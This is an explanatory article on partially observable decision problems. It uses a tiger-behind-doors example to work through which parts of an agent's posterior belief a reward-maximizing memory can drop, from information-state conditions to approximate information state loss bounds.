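# Why reward-maximizing agents may keep only part of the posterior over hidden states

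## What is a posterior over hidden states, and what does an agent use it for?

An agent acts under partial observability when it must choose actions without seeing the full state of its world. A robot in an office building may know only that it is at some corridor junction, and a card player sees only one of several hands. The posterior, or belief, is the probability distribution over the hidden states given everything the agent has observed and done, and it is the most the agent could know about them. An ideal observer is an exact calculation of this distribution using Bayes' rule and the true model of the task.

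Researchers test trained agents against this standard by reading out what a network's memory holds about the hidden state and comparing it with the ideal observer's posterior. The two can disagree even when the agent plays perfectly, meaning that no other way of acting would earn more reward on average. The memory may be faulty and the test too easy to expose the fault, or the missing part of the posterior may be useless for the task, in which case nothing needs fixing. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what an agent uses the posterior for.

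### Acting without seeing the state

The usual mathematical model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, build it from six components:

- a set of states S and a set of actions A;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
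- a reward function R(s, a);
- a set of possible observations, and an observation function O(o | s′, a), the probability of observing o after action a has led to s′.

"Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier history does not help predict the next state or the reward. The agent never receives the state s itself. After each action, it receives a reward and an observation that is only statistically related to the new state.

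The history is the record of all observations and actions so far, and a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every history. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a robot with no memory, which responds only to its latest observation, would do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. Storing the entire history avoids this problem, but *The Bayesian Agent* (2012), an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time, and it becomes hard even to specify an action for each. The agent needs a compressed version of the history that it can compute step by step, from its previous memory and the newest observation.

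The posterior is such a compression. Write b(s) for the probability that the current belief assigns to state s. After action a and observation o, the new belief b′ is

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum applies the dynamics to the old belief to give the probability of each s′ before the observation. The factor O then weights each s′ by how likely the observation is in that state. The denominator is the total probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

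A small example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows both movements. Four cells lie in a row from west to east. The third is the goal, which the agent recognises on arrival, and the other three look identical. Moves succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise go the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent starts with probability 1/3 on each ordinary cell, moves east and does not see the goal. Its belief over the four cells becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, its belief is 0.10, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. Most of the probability has moved to the fourth cell, even though both observations were the same.

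### A tiger behind one of two doors

Kaelbling and colleagues also use a toy problem with a tiger, and this report uses a slightly simpler version of it from here on. The tiger is behind the left or the right door with equal probability. Opening the door without the tiger gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. Opening either door ends the episode. Instead of opening a door, the agent can listen, which gives a reward of −1. It then hears a sound from the tiger's side with probability 0.85 and from the other side with probability 0.15. Rewards are not discounted, so later ones count as much as early ones.

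The tiger does not move, so the agent needs only the second half of the update. If the first sound comes from the left, the product for "left" is 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 and the product for "right" is 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. They sum to 0.5, so the posterior for "left" is 0.425 / 0.5 = 0.85. If the second sound also comes from the left, the products are 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 and 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, and the posterior rises to 0.7225 / 0.745 = 0.970. If the second sound comes from the right instead, both products are 0.1275 and the posterior returns to 0.5.

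Opposite sounds therefore cancel, and their order does not matter. The posterior depends only on k, the number of sounds from one side minus the number from the other. Each net sound multiplies the odds for its side by 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.67.

### What the posterior is worth

To act on a belief, the agent has to know what each action can be expected to earn. The action-value function Q(b, a) is the expected total reward of taking action a at belief b and acting optimally ever after:

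Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) maxₐ′ Q(b′, a′)

The first term is the expected immediate reward. The second is the value of the best next action at the updated belief b′, averaged over the possible observations. The discount factor γ sets the weight on later rewards and equals 1 in the Tiger task. Opening a door ends the episode, so only the first term remains for that action.

For the Tiger task, the whole function fits in a small table. "Open" means opening the door away from the sounds (either door at k = 0), and "listen" means listening once more and then acting optimally.

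| Net count k | Posterior for the favoured side | Q of opening | Q of listening | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45.0 | 5.16 | listen |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | 6.16 | listen |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.68 | 7.84 | listen |
| 3 | 0.9945 | 9.40 | 8.58 | open |

At k = 2, opening a door has an expected reward of 6.68, but listening once more is better. The next sound agrees with the earlier ones with probability 0.829, which takes the agent to k = 3, worth 9.40. Otherwise the agent returns to k = 1, worth 6.16. The average, minus 1 for listening, is 7.84. At k = 3 the agent does better by opening a door for 9.40, because no door gives more than 10 and listening again would therefore return at most 9.

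Regret is the expected reward that a policy loses compared with acting optimally on the exact posterior. In *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, Sinha and Mahajan (2024) write J for the expected total reward of a policy and J* for the best that any policy based on the full history can reach, so regret is J* − J. An impatient Tiger agent that opens at k = 2 listens about 2.7 times per episode, compared with 4.2 for the optimal policy, but it meets the tiger in 3% of episodes instead of 0.55%. It earns 3.99 on average and the optimal policy earns 5.16, so its regret is 1.17 even though its posterior is correct, because it acts on that posterior too early.

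### Why the posterior is enough

An agent can act optimally on the posterior alone. This result in control theory goes back to Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*. Bowyer (2021), in *Approximation Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs)*, retraces the proof, which works backwards from the last step.

At the last step, the best action is the one with the highest expected reward given the agent's history. That expected reward is Σₛ b(s) R(s, a), which depends on the history only through b. One step earlier, the expected immediate reward has the same form, but the agent must also account for the reward it can expect afterward. That later reward depends on the next belief, which the agent can compute from b, the action and the next observation. The probability of each observation also depends only on b and the action,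 so the best action again depends on the history only through b. The same argument applies to every earlier step.

Åström's theorem turns a problem with hidden states into a fully observed one whose state is a probability distribution. Bowyer believes this was the first appearance in the research literature of what people now call belief space. Åström also showed that, on the same task, an agent with partial information does no better than one that sees the state and no worse than one that gets no observations. In the Tiger task, an agent that saw the tiger would earn 10 and one that had to pick a door without listening would average −45. The listening agent's 5.16 lies between them.

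The theorem concerns the full distribution. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a single best guess cannot replace it, because the agent must take its own uncertainty into account. In the table, for example, the tiger's most probable location is the same at k = 1 and k = 3, but opening the opposite door loses 6.5 on average at k = 1 and gains 9.40 at k = 3.

### What a trained network carries, and how to read it

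Computing the posterior requires T and O. Sinha and Mahajan name this as a main limitation of the approach, because an agent that learns by trial and error does not have the model and so cannot run the Bayes update. It has to use another kind of agent memory, an internal state that it carries from step to step.

In a recurrent neural network this memory is a list of numbers, the hidden state h. At each step the network computes a new one from the previous one, the last action and the new observation:

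hₜ = u(hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) point out the parallel with the Bayes update, which computes bₜ from bₜ₋₁ and the same two inputs. A network could in principle learn to implement the Bayes update, and the parallel is a reason to check whether it does. In the method they use, the network outputs an estimate of Q for each action, and training adjusts its weights to bring each estimate closer to the reward received plus the discounted best estimate at the next step. The posterior does not appear in this rule, so if h comes to resemble b, it does so as a by-product of predicting reward.

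To find out whether it does, researchers often train a probe, a separate model that reads a chosen quantity out of the agent's memory. They let the trained agent play many episodes and record h and the ideal observer's posterior at each step. Without changing the agent, they then fit the probe to predict the posterior from h and test the probe on new episodes. A linear probe can use only a weighted sum of the numbers in h, while a more flexible one may be a small network. The choice of probe matters even in the tiger example. An agent that stores k has everything it needs to compute the posterior, but a straight line through the correct values at k = 0 and k = 1 gives 1.20 at k = 2, which is too large to be a probability.

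Mutual information avoids commitment to one form of readout. For two quantities X and Y it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

and it measures, in bits, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero when the two are independent, and one bit is the information in the answer to an even yes-or-no question. Recoding a quantity without loss leaves it unchanged, so a memory that stores k scores as high as one that stores the posterior itself. The tiger's location is one bit of uncertainty at the start, and a single sound supplies 0.39 bits about it. The same sound supplies a full bit about the posterior after one listen, which is either 0.85 or 0.15 for "left" with equal probability. A memory can therefore contain everything there is to know about the posterior and still leave much of the hidden state open.

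For real networks, nobody knows the joint distribution p(x, y) in closed form. Lambrechts and colleagues therefore estimate the mutual information by training another network to maximize a lower bound on it, so a low estimate may be due to a weak estimator instead of low mutual information.

### Why a sufficient memory may still hold too much

Åström's result shows that the posterior is sufficient for optimal control, but not that it is necessary. The complete history is also sufficient, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out, but that doesn't mean an agent must remember every sound in order. *The Bayesian Agent* calls the posterior a minimal sufficient statistic, meaning that an agent can't discard any more without losing information about the state of the world. An agent that works for reward has a narrower purpose and may need to remember less.

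In the Tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent with exactly one decision left can discard the posterior without losing any expected reward. Suppose it can still choose to listen, for a reward of −1. Opening a door is then the best choice only if the posterior probability that the tiger is behind the other door is at least 0.90. If neither door meets that threshold, the agent should listen. It could therefore replace the posterior with a label that has three values: open left, open right, or listen. Beliefs of 0.5 and 0.85 would both be stored as "listen", so no probe of the agent's memory could distinguish them.

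Over longer stretches, the agent must also be able to use its current label to find the next one. Kaelbling and colleagues show that this is often possible with a structure they call a plan graph. Each node specifies an action, each possible observation leads to a next node, and the agent keeps track only of its current node. In general, a node represents a region of beliefs. In their tiger problem, the tiger hides again at random after the agent opens a door, and later rewards count for less. Following the graph there means listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. When they lower the reliability of listening from 0.85 to 0.65, the required lead rises to five and the graph grows. They know of no way to bound the size of the best graph in advance from the size of the problem.

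## Which parts of the posterior can be dropped at no cost?

An agent that stores only its current node in a plan graph discards every difference between the beliefs that node covers. Kaelbling and colleagues build such a graph for a problem they solve on the full posterior. A general answer needs a test that applies to any summary of the history and covers later choices as well as the present one.

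### Two conditions on a summary

Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning in partially observed systems*, state such a test. Let z be the value of the summary after a given history, and z′ its value one step later. The summary is an information state if two equations hold for every history and every action a:

- P1 (reward): E[R | history, a] = E[R | z, a]
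- P2 (self-prediction): Pr(z′ | history, a) = Pr(z′ | z, a)

P1 means that once z is known, the rest of the history cannot improve the forecast of the next reward R. P2 means the same for the summary's next value.

Neither condition is enough alone. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bridging State and History Representations* that a constant summary trivially satisfies P2, because its next value is always known. A summary could also forecast every reward correctly, as P1 requires, without distinguishing a good lottery ticket from a bad one before the draw, because neither pays anything until then.

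Together, the two conditions preserve the action-value function Q. The proof works backwards from the end, like Åström's, with z in place of the posterior. After the last step there is no reward left, so the value is zero whatever the history. Now suppose that the best achievable value at the next step depends on the history only through z′, and write it V(z′). Then

Q(history, a) = E[R | history, a] + E[V(z′) | history, a] = E[R | z, a] + E[V(z′) | z, a]

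We can replace the history with z in the first term because of P1, and in the second because of P2. So the Q of every action, and therefore the best value, depends on the history only through z. This is the assumption needed to repeat the argument one step earlier. Sinha and Mahajan give the corresponding result for discounted tasks with no last step.

Since neither equation contains a hidden state, z need not be a distribution. Subramanian and colleagues give the example of a machine that wears out unseen while an agent decides when to stop and inspect it. The machine's condition after the last inspection and the time since then form an information state. The agent can store this pair without knowing how fast the machine wears, but it would need to know that to compute the posterior.

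P2 can be awkward to check, because the summary appears on both sides. Subramanian and colleagues therefore offer a pair of conditions that can take its place:

- P2a (recursive update): z′ = φ(z, a, o) for some function φ
- P2b (observation prediction): Pr(o | history, a) = Pr(o | z, a)

If P2a and P2b both hold, so does P2. The probability of z′ is the total probability of the observations that φ maps to it, and under P2b, z determines those probabilities. The posterior meets P1, P2a and P2b. The paper's example of an irrelevant state component, described below, meets P2 but not P2b, even though the abstract describes the two definitions of an information state as equivalent.

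P2 doesn't guarantee a recursive update either. In the Tiger task, let k be the number of sounds from the left minus the number from the right. A summary that records only the size of the lead, |k|, satisfies P2 because the chance that the next sound agrees with the majority depends only on |k|. But an agent that stored |k| = 1 and then heard a sound from the left could not tell whether the lead had grown to 2 or shrunk to 0. If the agent could only listen or have a host open whichever door the sounds favoured, |k| would also satisfy P1, but the agent still could not update it.

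An appendix to the paper by Ni and colleagues gives a proof that P2 implies P2a, but |k| is a counterexample. The proof assumes that learning the next observation cannot make the old history informative again. This assumption fails in the Tiger task, because once the agent has heard the new sound, the new |k| depends on which side was ahead. Recursive updating must therefore be a separate assumption. Sinha and Mahajan build it into their definition of agent memory, and Ni and colleagues assume it throughout.

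### Variables that have no bearing on reward

Subramanian and colleagues give an example of what an agent can ignore under P1 and P2. The state has two components, s¹ and s², and the agent observes both at every step. The reward depends only on s¹ and the action, and so does the next value of s¹, so s¹ alone is an information state. It fails P2b because it does not predict the next observation, which includes s². They compare this to the noisy-TV problem, in which a screen of random images keeps producing observations that no agent can learn to predict.

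The Tiger task can have an irrelevant component too. Before the episode starts, a hidden coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, independently of where the tiger is. The coin affects only a lamp, which flashes gold or silver each time the agent listens. The flash matches the coin (gold for heads, silver for tails) with probability 0.85.

The ideal observer tracks both the coin and the tiger. Let c be the number of gold flashes minus the number of silver ones. The posterior for heads is 0.85 at c = 1 and 0.970 at c = 2, the same values as for the tiger. Neither the starting odds nor the signals link the two variables, so the joint posterior is the product of the separate ones, and computing it requires both k and c.

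An agent needs only k to maximize reward. The expected reward of opening a door depends only on the tiger's side, so k satisfies P1. The probabilities of the next sound also depend only on k, so it satisfies P2. An agent that forgets every flash has zero regret, and a probe on its memory would predict the coin no better than guessing. The same memory fails P2b because the probability that the next flash is gold depends on c, rising from 0.5 at c = 0 to 0.846 at c = 3. The coin is a nuisance variable, which is a hidden variable that the agent gets evidence about but that affects neither rewards nor anything that affects rewards.

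The coin's independence from the tiger matters. Suppose the coin shows heads in 90% of the episodes with the tiger on the left and in 10% of the others. The first flash is then gold with probability 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78 if the tiger is on the left, and with probability 0.22 if it is on the right. The flash is now nearly as informative about the tiger as a sound, even though the coin still has no effect on any reward. In one version of their example, Subramanian and colleagues let the irrelevant component depend on the relevant one. This does no harm there because the agent sees the relevant component directly and doesn't need to infer it from the other.

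### When the mean is enough

An agent can sometimes drop part of the posterior over relevant variables. In linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, the state is a list of real numbers, such as a vehicle's position and speed. The next state and the observation are linear functions of the current state and action plus Gaussian noise, and the cost is quadratic. Subramanian and colleagues list the posterior mean as an information state for this problem.

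The full posterior here is a Gaussian, which has a mean and a covariance. The Kalman filter, the Bayes update for this case, computes the covariance from the noise levels and the number of steps taken, without using the observed values, so all histories of the same length give the same covariance. With a single state variable s and a cost of s², the expected cost is the square of the mean plus the variance. The variance is the same for every history at that step, so only the mean distinguishes histories, and P1 holds. The next mean is a linear prediction from the present one plus a random correction whose typical size also depends only on the step, so P2 holds. With ten state variables, the agent can store the 10 numbers in the mean and drop the 55 that describe the covariance.

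A single best guess fails to replace a distribution only when agents with the same best guess can differ in their uncertainty. In LQG control, two agents at the same step have the same covariance, so the mean is enough. If an agent could give up some reward for a sharper measurement, its covariance would depend on its earlier choices, and it would have to track more than the mean.

### Why five identical choices need five memories

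The optimal Tiger policy opens a door when |k| reaches 3. Write V(k) for the value of acting optimally from a lead of k. Opening at 3 gives V(3) = 9.40, and the values of listening in the earlier Tiger table follow from three equations:

- V(0) = −1 + V(1)
- V(1) = −1 + 0.745 V(2) + 0.255 V(0)
- V(2) = −1 + 0.829 V(3) + 0.171 V(1)

The first two equations give V(1) = V(2) − 1.68. Substituting this into the third gives V(2) = 7.84, so V(1) = 6.16 and V(0) = 5.16. Negative counts have the same values by symmetry. Listening is strictly better than opening either door at all five counts from −2 to 2.

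One label, "listen", could stand for all five counts in the current choice, but not in later ones. If the next sound comes from the left, an agent that was at k = 2 should open the right-hand door, while an agent that was at k = 1 should listen again. The same argument separates any two of the five counts. If sounds keep coming from the left, the agent with the higher count reaches k = 3 first and should open the right-hand door while the other should still be listening. The memory therefore needs a separate value for each of the five counts, and two more for k = 3 and k = −3, where the agent opens different doors.

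An agent that merges k = 1 with k = 2 must respond the same way in both cases when it hears another sound from the favoured side. If it keeps listening, it never opens a door. If it opens a door, it does so at a lead of two, which makes it the impatient agent, with a regret of 1.17.

A distinction is safe to drop only if dropping it never changes the optimal action in any possible future. A memory is action-sufficient if the agent can update it from step to step and it always determines an optimal action. Two histories can share a value of such a memory if the same action is best after both, now and after any further observations they might both receive. The seven counts are action-sufficient, and no smaller memory would be.

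The count of seven applies to what an agent carries from one step to the next. Ni and colleagues note that a recurrent network satisfies P2a by design, but a Transformer does not. A Transformer can reread the history at each step and recompute the lead, so the part of the network that determines its action could contain only "listen" at all five counts.

### A variable that matters for value but not for action

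In a variant of the task, the agent sees a card only once, before the first listen. The card shows either 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the task multiplies every reward in the episode, including the penalty for listening, by that number.

The multiplier never changes what the agent should do, because doubling all rewards doubles the Q of every action and so leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. An agent that forgets the card and stores k plays optimally in both kinds of episode. It earns 7.74 on average, midway between 5.16 and 10.32, and no agent can earn more.

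P1 still requires the agent to remember the card. At k = 3, opening the right door has an expected reward of 9.40 in one kind of episode and 18.80 in the other. The best forecast from k alone is 14.10, which is off by 4.70 in every episode. A memory without the multiplier is therefore not an information state, even though it loses no reward. This shows that P1 and P2 are sufficient but not necessary for optimal action. An agent required to satisfy them could forget the coin but would have to remember the card.

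The agent can forget the card only because the multiplier applies to every reward. Suppose the card showed 1 or 4 and multiplied only the door rewards. In episodes with a 4, the penalty for listening would be small compared with the door rewards, and at k = 3 the agent would do better to listen again. It would then have to remember the card to act well.

### From the best action to the full belief

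A memory is value-sufficient if the agent can update it and it determines the expected return of every action. Two notions fall between value sufficiency and the full belief. One is the information state, and the other is a memory that satisfies P1, P2a and P2b, which can be called the observation-predicting state. The table lists the notions from least to most demanding and shows what the smallest memory of each kind contains in the Tiger task with the coin and the multiplier.

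| Notion | What the memory determines | Count k | Multiplier | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-sufficient | an optimal action, now and later | −3 to 3 | drop | drop |
| Value-sufficient | Q of every action | every value | keep | drop |
| Information state | expected reward and its own next value | every value | keep | drop |
| Observation-predicting state | expected reward, its own update and the next observation | every value | keep | keep |
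| Full belief | probability of every hidden state | every value | keep | keep |

The count has no upper limit from the second row on because those definitions cover all histories, including ones where the agent listens longer than it should. At k = 4, opening is worth 9.89 instead of 9.40.

Ni and colleagues prove that, for agents that act on histories, each of the first three notions follows from the next one down. If the agent can update its memory, the proofs are short. P2a and P2b together imply P2. An information state determines Q by the backward proof above, and an agent that knows Q can pick the action with the highest value. The full belief determines the expected reward, the next observation and its own update. None of these implications holds in reverse. The multiplier example shows that the first notion can hold without the second, and the coin example shows that an information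 state need not predict observations.

A value-sufficient memory need not be an information state. For example, an agent may hold one of two lottery tickets with the same expected value, where one pays 1 for certain and the other pays 0 or 2 with equal probability. The agent learns which ticket it holds, and it hears the prize announced one step before payment. A memory that ignores the ticket type and records only the announced prize determines the expected return at every moment, and the agent can update it. But this memory fails P2 because it is the same for both tickets before the announcement, while the next recorded value is certain to be 1 with one ticket and is never 1 with the other.

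For such memories, P2 is the only missing piece. Ni and colleagues show that a summary that determines Q and predicts itself also determines the expected reward, because the reward is what remains after subtracting later value from Q:

E[R | z, a] = Q(z, a) − γ E[maxₐ′ Q(z′, a′) | z, a]

They use this to sort training methods by the summary that an ideally trained network would learn. A recurrent network that learns only to estimate Q learns a value-sufficient memory. If it also learns to predict its own next memory, that memory is an information state. Methods that reconstruct observations produce an observation-predicting state. Each summary is the minimum that the network must keep, and experiments are needed to tell whether training removes anything beyond it.

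An observation-predicting state can omit information that the full belief includes, although Ni and colleagues treat the two as the same. Suppose the lamp flashes only once, at the start of the episode. The ideal observer's posterior for heads then stays at 0.85 or 0.15 until the end. The full belief has to include the coin, but an observation-predicting state can leave it out because no later observation depends on it.

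There are also intermediate cases. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman compare summaries of fully observed states in a small grid world where the agent can move, raise a counter or change a colour. The penalty for changing the colour depends on the current colour, and changing it is never worthwhile. None of the summaries includes the counter. One that preserves Q for every action must include the colour and both coordinates of the agent's position. One that preserves only the best action and its value can omit the colour, and one that preserves only the best action needs just one coordinate.

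For a single decision between two actions, it is enough to know the difference between their costs. In *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, Meng, Austin and Achim (2026) study an agent that must bring an object with a hidden orientation close to a goal point g on a plane, at a cost equal to the squared distance. The difference in expected cost between the two actions is

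κ − 2 g · d

Here d is the difference between the two mean end points, and κ is the difference between the end points' mean squared distances from the origin. The two coordinates of d, together with κ, determine which action is better for every goal, however complicated the posterior over orientations is, but they do not determine the cost of either action. Meng and colleagues prove that no shorter summary of the same linear form preserves the differences in cost exactly. If the goal never changed, a label naming the better action would be enough.

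### Compressing the posterior itself

Even a designer who has the exact model still has to find a summary that meets the criteria above. Poupart and Boutilier (2000), in *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs*, proposed judging an approximate belief by how much expected utility an agent loses by using it. A common alternative is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. In the Tiger task, that measure would penalise an error about the coin as heavily as the same error about the tiger.

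*Value-Directed Compression of POMDPs* (Poupart and Boutilier, 2002) turns this idea into conditions for compressing a belief without loss. The compressed belief must determine the expected reward and, for each action and observation, the next compressed belief. The paper omits the division in Bayes' rule, so the entries of an updated belief sum to the probability of the observation rather than one.

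A simple procedure finds the smallest lossless linear compression. It starts with the vector that lists the reward in each state and multiplies it by the update matrix for each action and observation. It keeps each product that is not a weighted sum of the vectors already kept, then multiplies the new vectors in the same way until nothing new appears. The compressed belief consists of the dot products of the original belief with these vectors. On a test problem with 32 states, Poupart and Boutilier losslessly compressed the belief from 32 numbers to 7. They also argue that a problem with random transitions and rewards would almost certainly have no lossless compression, so such compression depends on structure in the task. For tasks without enough structure, they propose compressions that lose a little reward, with a bound on the loss.

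"Lossless" here means that the compressed belief gives the correct value of every policy, including bad ones. This is a stronger requirement than preserving the values of optimal behaviour, and it means the coin must be kept. For example, the expected reward of a poor policy that opens a door as soon as the lamp flashes gold depends on how likely the next flash is to be gold, and therefore on the coin. The Tiger task with the coin has four joint states, so the procedure keeps all four dimensions. If the designer first merges observations that differ only in the colour of the flash, the procedure drops the coin and needs only two dimensions.

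### Enough to act on, but not to learn from

An action-sufficient memory loses nothing once the agent has a good policy for it, but finding that policy is harder. Walsh and colleagues restate their 2006 results on planning with summaries of states. If the summary preserves Q, or only the best action and its value, the best plan for the summarised problem is also optimal in the original one, but the plan can be suboptimal if only the best action is preserved. Q-learning, which estimates Q from experience, can fail on such a summary in the same way.

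An agent at a junction can go left for a reward of 0 or right for a reward of 1. Each corridor ends at a lever, and pulling it is the best action in both places. The left lever gives a reward of 10 and the right lever gives 0. A summary that merges the two corridor ends still determines the best action everywhere, which is to go left and then pull. But a planner that uses the merged state assigns both ends the same value, so it sends the agent right for the extra 1, and the agent receives a total of 1 instead of 10.

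Walsh and colleagues add that policy search may still work in such cases, because it tries out whole policies and compares their total rewards without needing to assign a value to the merged state. At the junction, it would find that going left and pulling the lever earns 10 and going right earns 1.

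## How much reward can be lost by dropping parts that matter a little?

An agent can forget a nuisance variable without losing reward, but many details of a history slightly affect reward. A summary that omits them violates P1 or P2, the two conditions that preserve the value of every action, and the agent may receive less reward. Subramanian and colleagues prove an upper bound on this loss that depends on how much the summary violates each condition in a single step.

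### Two errors in place of two equations

An approximate information state (AIS) is a summary z with two forecasts attached. The forecast r̂(z, a) estimates the expected reward of action a, and P̂(z′ | z, a) estimates the distribution of the summary's next value. For every history and every action, the forecasts must satisfy

- AP1 (reward): | E[R | history, a] − r̂(z, a) | ≤ ε
- AP2 (self-prediction): d( Pr(z′ | history, a), P̂(z′ | z, a) ) ≤ δ

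Here d is a distance between probability distributions. When ε and δ are both zero, the conditions reduce to P1 and P2. Every summary of a task with bounded rewards is an AIS for large enough ε and δ, so the definition does not separate good summaries from bad ones.

Both errors are worst cases over all histories, so if the reward forecast is wrong by 5 after one rare history and exact after all others, ε is still 5.

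For d, Subramanian and colleagues use an integral probability metric. It starts from a class F of test functions, each of which assigns a number to every possible outcome. The distance between two distributions μ and ν is the largest gap between expected values that any function in the class can produce:

d(μ, ν) = sup | E_μ[f] − E_ν[f] |, over all f in F

This suits the purpose because an agent that plans with P̂ uses it only to compute the expected value of V̂(z′), its estimate of the best achievable value at the next step.

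If F contains all functions with values between −1 and 1, the distance is the total variation distance, the sum of the absolute differences in probability (many texts use half this sum). Suppose a Tiger agent at a lead of two uses the forecast for a lead of one. It then gives the next sound a probability of 0.745 of agreeing with the majority, instead of 0.829. The probabilities of both outcomes are off by 0.084, so the distance is 0.168. The next sound changes the lead to either three, which is worth 9.40, or one, which is worth 6.16, so the agent undervalues listening by 0.084 × (9.40 − 6.16) = 0.27.

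Values such as 9.40 lie outside the range of the test functions, so the distance needs a scale factor ρ(V̂):

| E_μ[V̂] − E_ν[V̂] | ≤ ρ(V̂) × d(μ, ν)

For total variation, ρ(V̂) is half the gap between the highest and lowest values of V̂. In the Tiger task, values range from 0, once the episode is over, to almost 10, so ρ is about 5. The inequality then allows an error of up to 0.84, while the actual error is 0.27. If all next summaries had the same value, ρ would be zero and a wrong forecast of the next summary would do no harm.

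Total variation distance doesn't depend on how close a wrong forecast is to the truth. If the memory is a single number that is certain to be 0.71 at the next step, a forecast of 0.70 has the maximum distance, 2. The Kantorovich metric allows only test functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance, so it puts the same forecast 0.01 from the truth. The factor ρ(V̂) is then the steepest slope of the value function V̂. If V̂ changes by at most 5 per unit, the wrong forecast changes it by at most 0.05, so errors in self-prediction matter less when the value function is smoother.

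### From one-step errors to lost reward

Consider a task with T steps and no discounting. The agent plans as if both forecasts were correct, working backwards from the last step:

Q̂ₜ(z, a) = r̂ₜ(z, a) + E[V̂ₜ₊₁(z′)], with z′ drawn from P̂ₜ

V̂ₜ(z) is the highest of these action values. Let αₜ be a limit on the error in Q̂ₜ. The reward forecast contributes at most εₜ. The forecast of the next summary contributes at most ρ(V̂ₜ₊₁) δₜ. V̂ₜ₊₁ may itself be wrong by up to αₜ₊₁. Together,

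αₜ = εₜ + ρ(V̂ₜ₊₁) δₜ + αₜ₊₁

After the last step α is zero, so the recursion unrolls to

αₜ = εₜ + Σ [ ρ(V̂ᵢ) δᵢ₋₁ + εᵢ ], summed over i = t+1, …, T

Subramanian and colleagues prove that Q̂ₜ(z, a) is within αₜ of the true Qₜ(history, a) for every history and action. They also prove that always picking the action with the highest Q̂ loses at most 2αₜ in reward from step t onward. The bound is 2αₜ because the agent may undervalue the best policy by αₜ and overvalue its own by the same amount.

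Errors accumulate over the horizon because the value of an action includes all later rewards, and each later forecast can be wrong. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0 at each of ten steps, α₁ is 0.5. Errors in self-prediction can accumulate faster because ρ grows with the gap between good and bad summaries, which tends to be wider when more steps remain.

In a discounted task with no last step and the same errors throughout, the recursion becomes α = ε + γρ(V̂*)δ + γα, where V̂* is the value function that the agent computes from its forecasts. Solving for α gives the second theorem:

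α = ( ε + γ ρ(V̂*) δ ) / (1 − γ)

The loss is again at most 2α. If rewards span a range of width W and d is total variation, ρ(V̂*) is at most W / (2(1 − γ)), and the limit on the loss becomes

2ε / (1 − γ) + γ δ W / (1 − γ)²

With W = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 20ε + 90δ. At γ = 0.99 it is 200ε + 9,900δ, so a guarantee for a patient agent requires very accurate self-prediction.

### The same bound with and without a loss

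Suppose an agent is permanently in situation A or situation B, and a signal at the start shows which. Action x gives a reward of 0.5 per step in A and 0.4 in B, and action y gives no reward in either. If the agent's memory doesn't retain the signal, the agent can't distinguish A from B. The best single estimate of x's reward is then 0.45, which is off by 0.05 in both situations, so ε = 0.05. The memory has only one possible value, so its next value can be predicted perfectly and δ = 0. At a discount factor of 0.9, α is 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5 and the agent can lose at most 1.0. It actually loses nothing, because x is the better action in both situations.

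Now suppose y gives a reward of 0.4 in A and 0.5 in B. The errors and the bound stay the same, but both actions have a forecast reward of 0.45. If the agent settles on x, it loses 0.1 at every step in situation B, for a discounted total of 0.1 / 0.1 = 1.0. The bound is therefore as tight as it can be for these values of ε, δ and γ. No formula based only on these three values can distinguish the harmless merger from the harmful one, because the harm depends on whether the merger changes how the actions rank.

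For the same reason, a designer can't use the bound to rank parts of the posterior by their relevance to action. The card in the Tiger task, which multiplies every reward by 1 or 2, is an extreme case. Suppose an episode is limited to four actions, and the agent remembers k but forgets the card. At each step, its reward forecast is least accurate for opening the door that the sounds come from. That forecast is off by 22.5 after no sounds, 41.8 after one, 48.3 after two and 49.7 after three, if all come from the same side. Since δ = 0, α₁ is the sum of these errors, 162, and the bound on the loss is about 325. The total reward in such an episode lies between −206 and 20, so a loss of 325 is impossible, and the actual loss from forgetting the card is zero. A designer who dropped the parts with the smallest bounds first would drop the A/B signal before the card, even in the version where the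 signal is worth up to 1.0.

Measuring the error in the posterior, instead of in the forecasts, can make the guarantee looser still. Subramanian and colleagues consider a summary from which one can recover the posterior to within η, the sum of the absolute errors in its probabilities. With ‖r‖ for the largest absolute reward, they show that the loss is at most

2η‖r‖ / (1 − γ) + 6γη‖r‖ / (1 − γ)²

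This bound improves on a 2019 bound by François-Lavet and colleagues, which had (1 − γ)³ in the denominator. In their Tiger experiments, the tiger hides again each time the agent opens a door, and γ is 0.95. If the agent rounds its posterior to whole percentages, η is 0.01, the new bound is 2,320 and the old one is 16,000. Both exceed 2,200, the difference between the best and worst conceivable totals. Yet the rounding is harmless, because leads of zero to three still have distinct posteriors.

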